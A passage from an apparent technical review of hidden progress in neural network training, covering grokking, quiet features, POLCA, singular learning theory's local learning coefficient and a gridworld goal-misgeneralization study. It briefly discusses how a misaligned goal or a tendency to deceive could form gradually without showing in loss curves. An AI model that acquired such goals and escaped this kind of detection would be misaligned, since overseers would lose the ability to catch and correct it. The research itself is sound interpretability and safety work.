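The model learned different partial solutions on other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for example, the model on the plateau got only the leading digit of the answer right, and that digit is always 0 or 1. When the task was to keep repeating the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition seems to be easy for a transformer to learn, which may be why the model learns it first.

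Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in large language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to over 0.9 within a few training steps, and many of the outputs were a single token repeated. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 by step 600. This is weaker evidence than the small-model experiments because it covers only the repetition and the parallel vectors. Hidden progress could not be measured in the same way, since ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare with the model's.

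### Quiet features

A model may also learn to compute useful intermediate results before it can produce the final answer. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such results in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the shortest path through a network, and choosing the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. Across 18,544 training runs, they recorded the lowest loss achieved at each compute budget. In six tasks, this loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell rapidly. They found similar drops within single training runs. Because they plotted cross-entropy rather than a pass-or-fail score, a scoring threshold cannot explain the drops.

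Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to see what the models had learned before the loss dropped. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts one piece of information, such as whether there is a 1 to carry, from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. If the probe does better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, training has made that information easier to extract. Well before the loss dropped, probes could extract some of the intermediate results for addition, multiplication, breadth-first search (a way of exploring a graph) and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

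Binary addition shows why a feature can be quiet, that is, learned without lowering the loss. Each digit of the answer depends on three bits: the two digits in that column and the carry from the column before. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. If a model has worked out the carry and one of the digits but not the other, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its loss on that position is still 0.693. With all three bits, the loss can fall to zero. Naidu and colleagues suggest that their tasks are often all-or-nothing, so partial progress hardly lowers the loss.

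The presence of a feature does not mean that the model uses it. To test this, they changed the network's activation x just enough that the probe, which has weights w and threshold term b, gave each answer a probability of 0.5:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

This removes what the probe can read and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

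| Feature removed | Addition, 16 bits | Addition, 32 bits | Addition, 64 bits | Multiplication, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 | −20.3 |
| Next digit of the first number | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 | −0.05 |

In breadth-first search, removing the list of places still to explore lowered performance by 43.6 points. So these models mostly used the features, but not always. In 16-bit addition, a probe could read the next digit of the first number, but removing that direction made no difference.

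These results do not quite establish that the quiet features caused the later drop. In the 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report that the addition models' loss was below 10⁻⁹ before the ablation. These models had already solved the task, so the ablation does not show that a model needs the feature to leave the plateau. Many of the quiet features also became harder for probes to read after the drop, which may mean that the finished models represent the same information in another way. A stronger test would be to suppress the carry feature throughout training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT, and see whether the loss still dropped.

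### Grokking: which curve is flat?

The best-known case of hidden progress is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network learns its training examples almost perfectly, keeps failing on all other examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting those right too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in detail what happens in between in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

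The network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is once around the clock and 37 further, so the answer is 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The training loss fell quickly to near zero and then stayed flat. The test loss stayed high and mostly flat for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), then dropped suddenly.

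By analysing the finished network, Nanda and colleagues found that it really does treat numbers as positions on a circle. It turns each number a into an angle 2πka/113, for five whole-number frequencies k. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum, and scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single low frequency, a neighbouring answer would score nearly as well. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

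Once they knew the mechanism, they could go back through the checkpoints and measure how much of it was in place. They called such measurements progress measures and used two main ones. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circular method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the output loses those five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The two measures divide training into three phases:

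| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | The network memorises the training pairs. |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | The circular method gradually takes over from memorisation. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. |
| 9,400–14,000 | near zero | drops suddenly | The network loses its memorised answers. |

The main change came in the second phase, while both losses stayed flat. By the time of the sudden drop, the network had already learned the general method, and its remaining memorised answers were keeping the test loss high. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other group operations, such as combining two rearrangements into one. It also places the drop in the last phase, after restricted loss has started to fall.

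Nanda and colleagues attribute the change in the network to weight decay, not the training loss. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circular method solves the training examples with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it even when both methods have the same loss. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. The plotted loss leaves out weight decay, so the curve doesn't show the pressure that was changing the network.

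Grokking in this form depends on training many times on a small set of examples, whereas large language models are trained on much of their data only once or a few times. But the models with quiet features were never trained on the same example twice, so hidden progress does not require an early phase of memorisation.

### Flat loss above zero

The training loss in the grokking experiment was almost zero during the long wait, but a network can also reorganise itself while its loss is flat and well above zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, after training 20 small networks on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss of each network stayed at about 1.5 nats and varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

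All 20 networks gave the right answer to every training pair throughout this window. Their loss could still be high because cross-entropy also depends on confidence. A loss of 1.5 nats means a probability of about 0.22 for the correct answer. If the other 30 answers split the remaining 0.78 evenly, each gets about 0.026, so the correct answer is still by far the most probable.

The researchers also periodically fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training pairs, to test how good the features were. The new layer first reached 90% accuracy on new pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the network's own output layer first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. So for at least 3,000 updates, the network's features were good enough for a better output layer to generalise.

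The flatness depended on an unusual optimiser that moves the weights a fixed distance at each step, however small the gradient. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained deeper networks with a different update, the networks still learned to generalise, but their loss kept falling while they did. In a one-layer transformer trained with the original optimiser, the training loss rose while accuracy on new pairs approached 100%.

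In a related experiment, Kumar (2026, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*) trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network whose output depends on only a few directions in the input. When Kumar froze all the later layers and trained only the first, the loss stayed nearly flat, but the student's output became more sensitive to the right directions. When the later layers could learn again, the loss fell. The first layer's progress had barely lowered the loss because the later layers could not yet use it. The effect again depended on the optimiser, and some common settings disrupted it. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) makes the general point that a network may learn the relevant directions before its predictions use them effectively.

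### How many small drops make a smooth curve

The loss of a large language model falls gradually and smoothly for most of training, but this smooth decline could be the sum of many abrupt changes.

Loss can appear to fall smoothly even when a model learns each skill suddenly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 separate skills over 100,000 steps, one every 100 steps, and each skill instantly lowers the average loss by 0.002 nats, for a total fall of 2 nats. If researchers measure the loss every 100 steps, and random variation shifts each measurement by about 0.005 nats, they will not see any single skill being learned, because each drop is less than half the size of the noise. Averaging does not help much, because detecting one drop with reasonable confidence (three standard errors) would require about 113 measurements on each side of it, and the model would learn more than 200 other skills over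 that period.

A small drop in average loss can reflect a large drop on a few tokens. If a skill matters for only one token in 1,000, a 2-nat fall in loss on those tokens lowers the average by only 0.002 nats. A 2-nat fall is enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 0.10 to 0.74. A researcher who measured loss on those tokens alone would easily see the drop, but finding those tokens is difficult without knowing the skill in advance.

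One approach is to group tokens whose losses fall at the same time, but a single token can depend on several skills. To get the second digit of 907 + 526 = 1433, a model has to add 9 and 5 and keep the last digit of the sum. To get the third digit, it also has to carry the 1 from 7 + 6. If it learns these skills at different times, the loss on that digit combines several changes and may also fall smoothly.

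### Splitting the loss by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) uses a three-step method called POLCA to study what a model learns while its loss is flat or falls smoothly. POLCA splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement in parameter space.

1. **Choose directions.** A direction is a particular combination of changes to all the parameters. At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, leaving out directions they already have. They later discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole of training, since the network was probably just oscillating there.
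2. **Split each change in loss.** Between two checkpoints, they estimate how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement in each direction. The main part of the estimate is the slope of that example's loss in the direction, multiplied by how far the parameters moved that way. If the slope is −3 and the parameters moved by 0.01, the estimated change is −0.03 nats. A small correction allows for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives each example a separate loss curve for each direction.
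3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction, a clustering program groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes. The assumption is that examples whose loss fell at the same time and in the same direction depend on the same skill.

To test POLCA on a task with known skills, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers. When they clustered the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the clusters largely matched digit position (thousands, hundreds, tens or units). None corresponded to carrying, as at most 51% of the digits in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster did. An older method, which attributes changes in loss to individual parameters instead of directions, reached 79%.

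They then looked for hidden breakthroughs, which they define as those starting after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They dated each start with the formula Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which finds the point where the slope changes most. Hidden breakthroughs appeared in 35.5% of clusters with POLCA and in none with ordinary loss curves.

A control experiment with randomly chosen directions suggests that these two results are not equally secure. The best cluster was still 90% carries, but only 3.1% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs. The distinction between carrying and not carrying therefore appears under very different ways of splitting the loss, while the late breakthroughs depend heavily on the choice of directions. The breakthroughs can still be real, since the sharply curved directions are a feature of the loss surface itself, but the number found in a training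 run depends on the method used to count them.

The loss along one direction can fall suddenly without a sudden improvement in the model's answers, because movement in other directions also changes the loss on the same examples. In several of the POLCA clusters, the ordinary loss fell quite smoothly while the loss along one direction changed abruptly. In the worked example above, by contrast, each skill produces a sharp drop in loss on the tokens that need it.

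Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter language model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. For example, one cluster contained commas after a parenthetical phrase. Along another direction, the loss tended to fall for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and to rise for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Many of these changes again happened while the ordinary loss curves were smooth. The evidence is weaker here than in arithmetic because nobody knows the full list of skills that the clusters should match. The researchers chose the final labels by reading the ten examples nearest to the centre of each cluster.

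### When the loss does not move, has the model changed?

A flat training loss means that the model's average performance on the training examples has stayed about the same, but the model itself can still change. The grokking network, for example, replaced one method with another while its training loss was flat. Both methods gave the same answers on the training pairs but different answers on most of the other pairs.

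An objective could in principle change in the same way. If Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which meets only red doors in training, first headed for red things and later for doors, its regret curve could stay flat. The experiments on hidden progress found new features, new methods of calculation and better attention, but no such change of goal. Still, they show that the lack of a sudden drop in loss is poor evidence that the goal stayed the same.

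A plateau can mean that a model is learning something the training loss does not yet show, but it can also mean that the learning rate is too low or that the model lacks the capacity for the task. The curve can look the same in each case, so telling them apart takes another measurement. Most of the available measurements require researchers to know what they are looking for. A linear probe, for example, tests for a feature that researchers have specified in advance. Progress measures usually require even more knowledge. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive them from the mechanism the model has finished learning, and only then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could explain a sudden drop in test loss after it happened, but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

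POLCA works without such a list of skills, but it requires many closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far applied it only to their two small models, and they expect that larger models will require ways of choosing the directions that take less compute.

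## Why does training move in stages?

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers one explanation of why a model might jump from one kind of solution to another instead of improving gradually. It also defines a quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), that researchers can measure at any checkpoint without knowing in advance what the model might be learning. But the theory is about Bayesian learning, and its application to gradient descent is partly conjecture.

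### Weighing every possible solution

Gradient descent keeps one setting of the parameters and adjusts it. A Bayesian learner considers all possible settings at once. It starts with a prior, which gives each setting a probability before any data arrive, then raises the probability of settings that predict the training examples well and lowers that of the others. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* points out that this calculation is feasible for a network with 7 parameters but not for one with 7 billion. Theorists study Bayesian learning anyway because it is much easier to analyse than gradient descent.

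Suppose the settings fall into separate regions, each around its own best solution. A region's share of the posterior depends on how accurate its best solution is and on how many nearby settings are almost as accurate. An excellent solution may work only if its parameters are almost exactly right, while a mediocre one may work about as well even after large changes to its parameters. With little data, the mediocre solution can have the larger share because so many settings implement some version of it. As the amount of data grows, accuracy matters more, and at some point most of the posterior moves to the excellent solution.

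### What the LLC measures

Many different settings of a neural network can do exactly the same thing. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always six times the input. Then a = 2 and b = 3 is a perfect solution, and so is any other pair with a product of 6, such as a = 1 and b = 6. Together, these best settings form a curve. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, which have one best setting, with the loss rising around it in every direction like the sides of a bowl.

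The LLC measures how much room there is around a solution. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's, and call their volume V(ε). As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula has another factor, which changes much more slowly.)

With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A regular model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2, and redundancy lowers that figure. The tiny network has two parameters, but its LLC at a = 2 and b = 3 is only 1/2, because moving along the curve doesn't change the loss.

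The steepness of the bowl doesn't affect the LLC. A loss of 100w² confines w to a range a tenth as wide as w² does, but the range shrinks at the same rate as ε falls, so the LLC is still 1/2. In this theory, a solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that fewer of its parameters need precise values.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's free energy formula combines accuracy and simplicity in one number for each region:

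F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the region's best solution on them, λ is that solution's LLC, and the logarithm is natural. F is the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior, so the region with the lowest F has the most weight. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior.

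Each training example multiplies a solution's weight by e^(−L) on average, which gives e^(−nL) after n examples. By then, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best have lost most of their weight. The volume of the remaining settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ, or n^(−λ). Multiplying the weight by the volume gives e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the two terms, nL + λ log n.

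Now compare a simple, less accurate solution with a complex, more accurate one. Let δL be the difference between their losses and δλ the difference between their LLCs. The complex solution gains n × δL from its accuracy and loses δλ × log n from its complexity. The two solutions have equal free energy at the critical sample size n*, where these amounts are the same:

n* × δL = δλ × log n*

n* / log n* = δλ / δL

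If the complex solution's LLC is 10 higher and its loss is 0.01 nats lower, the right-hand side is 1,000. The answer is then about 9,100 examples, since the logarithm of 9,100 is about 9.1 and 9,100 divided by 9.1 is 1,000.

As the number of examples grows, most of the posterior shifts abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one, although neither solution changes. At 8,000 examples, the simple solution's free energy is 9.9 lower than the complex solution's, so its share of the posterior is about 19,000 times as large. At 10,000 examples, the complex solution's share is about 2,700 times as large as the simple solution's.

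### Estimating the LLC of a real network

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling instead. Starting from a checkpoint w*, a program takes many small random steps through parameter space. The gradient of the loss pulls it towards better settings, and another term, like a spring, keeps it near w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at w*)

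where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the random steps. If there is plenty of room around the checkpoint, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. If most movements do damage, it is high.

The estimate depends on settings that researchers must tune. If the spring is too weak, for example, the sampler may move to a solution with lower loss and produce a negative estimate. The method also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods on models simple enough to have an exact formula for the LLC, but no such formula exists for transformers. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their values for transformers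 are accurate, but have reason to believe that the estimates rank components correctly.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide two training runs into stages. They estimated it at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and set the stage boundaries at the points where the curve briefly stopped rising or falling. They checked whether anything had changed in the model during each stage only after they had set these boundaries.

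The first model was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
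| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

The model needs to know the order of the tokens to predict longer sequences. Hoogland and colleagues found that removing the model's position information raised its loss only from LM2 onwards. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also started to exchange information during LM2, before their attention patterns had changed measurably.

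The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden linear rule for turning a list of numbers x into a number y. The prompt contains examples of x and y, with a little noise added to y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The loss is the squared error.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
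|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to guess close to zero, the best guess without using the examples. |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples. |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero. |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It remained fragile on large inputs, and the loss of weights spread to earlier layers. |
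| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

During LR3 and LR4, the model's predictions got worse for inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. Such inputs were so rare in training that they hardly affected the average loss, which fell by only 0.12 over these two stages, although they took up 280,000 of the 500,000 steps. Judging by the loss curve alone, the model had nearly finished learning. The change in the LLC showed that something was happening, but Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to find out what.

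How far the loss fell was also a poor guide to how much the researchers could explain. The loss fell almost twice as much in stage LM5, where they found no significant change, as in stage LM3, where previous-token heads were forming.

The theory has trouble explaining stages in which the LLC falls. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one has the lower free energy at every sample size, so there is no critical size at which it becomes the preferred one. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the regression model became simpler only after 40,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. Grokking raises the same question, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that changes in the LLC track the onset of generalisation in networks that grok.

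Training runs with new seeds produced similar stages. But all of this evidence is correlational. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who intervened on grammatical attention in BERT, Hoogland and colleagues did not intervene on the LLC to see whether the model's development would change.

### Measuring one attention head at a time

A single LLC for the whole network can hide changes in its parts. In the same kind of two-layer language model, Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of individual attention heads by letting the sampler change only that head's weights.

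The attention heads' LLC curves looked alike early in training and then separated. Clustering the heads in each layer by these curves alone produced the same groups as classifying them by function. In the second layer, heads that performed simple tasks, such as induction or bracket matching, ended training with low LLCs. The heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more of the common token sequences in the training text.

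Wang and colleagues also changed the data they used to compute the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. As they had predicted, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher LLC on code than for the other head.

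Here researchers got a lead from the LLC without needing a prior theory of what the head did, and they could confirm that lead by other means. They still had to examine examples to interpret it.

### Does gradient descent follow the same rules?

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed a research programme based on the conjecture that most sudden transitions observed in training are also transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. They argue that the shape of the loss surface both determines which regions hold most of the posterior and steers gradient descent. They hope researchers can use measurements like the LLC to detect when and where structure is forming in a network, ideally in time to stop training before a model acquires misaligned values. In a comment on the post, John Wentworth gives another reason to focus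 on transitions, which is that people can extrapolate a model's behaviour between them, when it changes slowly, but not during them.

The conjecture could be false because gradient descent moves in small steps from its current position. A ridge of high loss can keep it from reaching a better region that a Bayesian learner would include from the start. In a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Vanessa Kosoy is otherwise enthusiastic about the programme but calls the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent one of the theory's two key missing pieces. The other is an explanation of what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general.

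The published numbers show that the connection is loose. In LM2, the LLC rose by 22.5 and the loss fell by 1.22. Putting these into the formula for the critical sample size gives about 80 examples, but the stage lasted 5,600 training steps, each with at least one example. The estimated LLCs may be wrong in absolute size, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, the formula can't predict the step at which a real network will change.

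Some evidence supports a weaker connection. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) compared Bayesian learning with gradient descent in very small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both moved abruptly between ways of encoding the input, and the LLC changed suddenly when they did. According to *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, gradient descent did not go through all of the Bayesian transitions, but Chen and colleagues suggest that each gradient descent transition has a Bayesian counterpart.

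Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. With reasonable settings, they find that the share of time gradient descent eventually spends in each place roughly matches a modified Bayesian posterior, once they account for which places it can reach. This supports using Bayesian ideas near the end of training. It offers less evidence about the order in which a network passes through earlier solutions, which a theory of stages has to explain.

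Another problem with the theory, separate from gradient descent, is that its free energy formula becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for a network with very many parameters and finite data, the formula's error could be enormous, perhaps even exponential in something like the number of parameters.

Using the LLC as a measurement relies on less of the theory than using it as an explanation. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model and uses it to study the network at that checkpoint. The amount of room around a checkpoint is a property of the loss surface, however the network got there. Even if the conjecture were false, a sudden change in the LLC would still be a good reason to look inside the network.

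### Diffuse changes and larger models

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists ways the programme could fail. Transitions might produce only a few important structures, while everything else develops gradually. They might also be so frequent that nobody can sort through them, or so large that each involves most of the network. Researchers might understand each structure separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the finished model.

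A new objective would be hard to catch as it forms if the model changed gradually or very frequently. A tendency to deceive, for instance, might depend on a large fraction of the parameters and build up through thousands of tiny changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale developments, such as the start of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. Measuring the LLC of one head at a time helps if a change is confined to a few heads, but not if it is spread thinly across all of them.

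The language model's stages can also be explained without Bayesian theory. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which depend on information about position, so the model could hardly have learned them in a different order. And when an ability needs several parts, it tends to improve slowly until they are all in place and then quickly. This explains LM2 to LM4 at least as well as the free energy formula does. It doesn't explain LR3 and LR4 as well, because the LLC fell in those stages while the loss hardly moved. Standard measures of the loss surface's curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in the regression model either, so the LLC detected something that more familiar measurements missed.

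Both of these models are tiny by current standards. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Hoogland and colleagues later cut this to about two hours per training run on Google's TPU chips by sampling less. The order of the early stages probably carries over to larger models, since Michaelov and colleagues saw a similar order in models with up to 12 billion parameters. But they measured only the models' predictions, so their results do not show whether the LLC would mark the same stages at that size.

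### Accuracy, simplicity and objectives

If training resembles Bayesian learning at all, it can favour a simple solution over one with lower loss. In the worked example above, the simple solution still has by far the larger share of the posterior at 5,000 examples, even though its loss is 0.01 nats higher. A model in the middle of a stage may therefore not be the best available solution for its training objective. Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning and test it in a small gridworld. They similarly predict that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

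When solutions have equal loss, only simplicity matters, and *Patterning* (2026) describes the LLC as determining which algorithm the posterior favours. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, every door in training is red. Suppose a model learns to predict the moves of someone who always walks to the door. If the solution that uses redness as a proxy has a lower LLC than the one based on doors, it has a lower free energy at every sample size, and more mazes of the same kind only increase its advantage.

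Now suppose that one maze in 10,000 has a blue door, and that the solution based on redness has a loss 1 nat higher on those mazes, so its average loss is 0.0001 nats higher. If the solution based on doors has an LLC 10 higher, the critical sample size is about 1.4 million mazes, of which about 140 have blue doors. A Bayesian learner would mostly rely on redness until then, and would then switch to doors quite suddenly. Its behaviour in mazes with blue doors would change completely, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0001 nats.

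The LLCs in this example are invented, and none of the experiments above compared the LLCs of different goals. A goal that is easy to state might need many precise parameters in a particular network. A change in the LLC would not show that a goal had changed, because learning a skill also changes the LLC. The largest change in either of Hoogland and colleagues' models, the rise of 149 in LR2, came when the regression model learned to infer a linear rule from examples.

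## Can a sudden improvement in reinforcement learning mark a change of goal?

A change of goal is hard to describe in a model that predicts text, but easier in an agent that moves around a grid, because an observer can see where the agent goes. Elliott and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated mouse and tracked its regret, its LLC and its complete behaviour throughout training. At one of the sharp falls in regret, the mouse began heading for a different place.

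### The mouse and the cheese

The mouse moves around an empty 11 by 11 grid surrounded by a wall. One square holds a piece of cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, discounted to γ^(T−1) if the mouse takes T moves.

A mixing parameter, α, sets the fraction of episodes in which the cheese is on a random square. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. When α is between 0 and 1, "go to the top-left corner" is therefore a proxy goal that succeeds in some episodes and fails in others.

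With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training usually passed through three policies:

| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | It takes a shortest route to the corner, through the cheese where possible. | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | It takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever that is. | 329 | 85 |

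Regret stayed roughly level while the mouse followed one policy and dropped sharply when it switched to the next. The LLC rose at each drop, as the theory of stagewise training predicts. The means come from 25 runs with different seeds, 23 of which showed all three policies.

The stages the mouse went through depended on α and γ. Elliott and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two, with 14 or 15 runs of each. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped the corner policy and went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. When γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7, it did so only in some runs. When γ is near 1, wasted moves reduce the return only slightly, so the mouse gains less by replacing its drift with a direct route to the corner. Counting the drops in a regret curve is therefore not enough to tell which policies the agent went through.

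In every run, the LLC also declined slowly during the later part of the cheese stage, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights grew throughout training, so the decline was not simply due to shrinking weights.

### Reading the whole policy

The mouse can be on any of 121 squares and the cheese on any of the other 120, which makes 14,520 possible states. Elliott and colleagues could compute the network's probability for each of the four moves in every state. They could also compute the regret exactly, since the best route is always a shortest path.

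They first identified the recurring policies by looking at many runs. Then they wrote each policy as a set of conditions on the move probabilities and, at each checkpoint, measured how far the network was from meeting them. They counted the network as following a policy if its distance was less than 15% of the largest possible distance. Thresholds between 12% and 16% gave similar timings, but higher thresholds detected the corner policy too early.

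The regret curve showed when the mouse's behaviour changed, but the map of its moves was needed to see how. A steep fall in regret would look much the same whether the mouse had stopped bumping into walls or started going somewhere else. Researchers cannot make such a complete map for a language model because it can receive far too many inputs.

### A goal or a missing skill?

The switch from the corner to the cheese looks like a change of goal. Elliott and colleagues point out that if they had stopped one of their runs at step 2,000, a designer who wanted a cheese-seeking mouse might have called the result misaligned.

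But the corner policy never moves right or down, so it fits equally well with a mouse that seeks only the cheese but has not yet learned to move in those directions. Such a mouse can take a shortest route to any cheese above it, to its left, or both, but can never reach cheese anywhere else. The corner policy gets exactly the same return as this mouse in every state. A mouse that sought only the corner would have no reason to go through the cheese, because eating it ends the episode before the mouse reaches the corner.

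A rarer policy supports the missing-skill description. In some runs, the mouse used only three directions for a while. When these were up, down and left, for example, it took a shortest route to any cheese that was not to its right. It seems to have been learning to use one direction at a time.

The earlier drop, from drifting to the corner policy, looks even more like a gain in skill. A drifting mouse also ends up in the corner, but slowly. If it starts on the top row, five squares from the corner, about half its moves are into the wall, so it needs ten moves on average instead of five. A mouse following the corner policy wastes no moves on the way, and it no longer misses cheese that it could reach by going up and left.

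An empty grid cannot show whether the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner, because it can get there by only moving up and left. A better test would add obstacles. If the mouse navigates around them to the corner and ignores cheese it could have reached, it has the skill to get to the cheese but is using that skill to reach the corner instead.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. Its capabilities fail to generalise if it stops doing anything sensible. Its goal misgeneralises if it still acts competently but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue something else. To tell these apart, they compare how probable the agent's path is under two mixtures. One consists of goal-directed agents, each with a different possible goal, and the other consists of "devices",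 which are fixed rules for acting without any goal. They count the policy as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first mixture.

They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small gridworld. One policy reliably went to the goal's old location, and the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a single route and acted randomly everywhere else, and the method gave it a probability of about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

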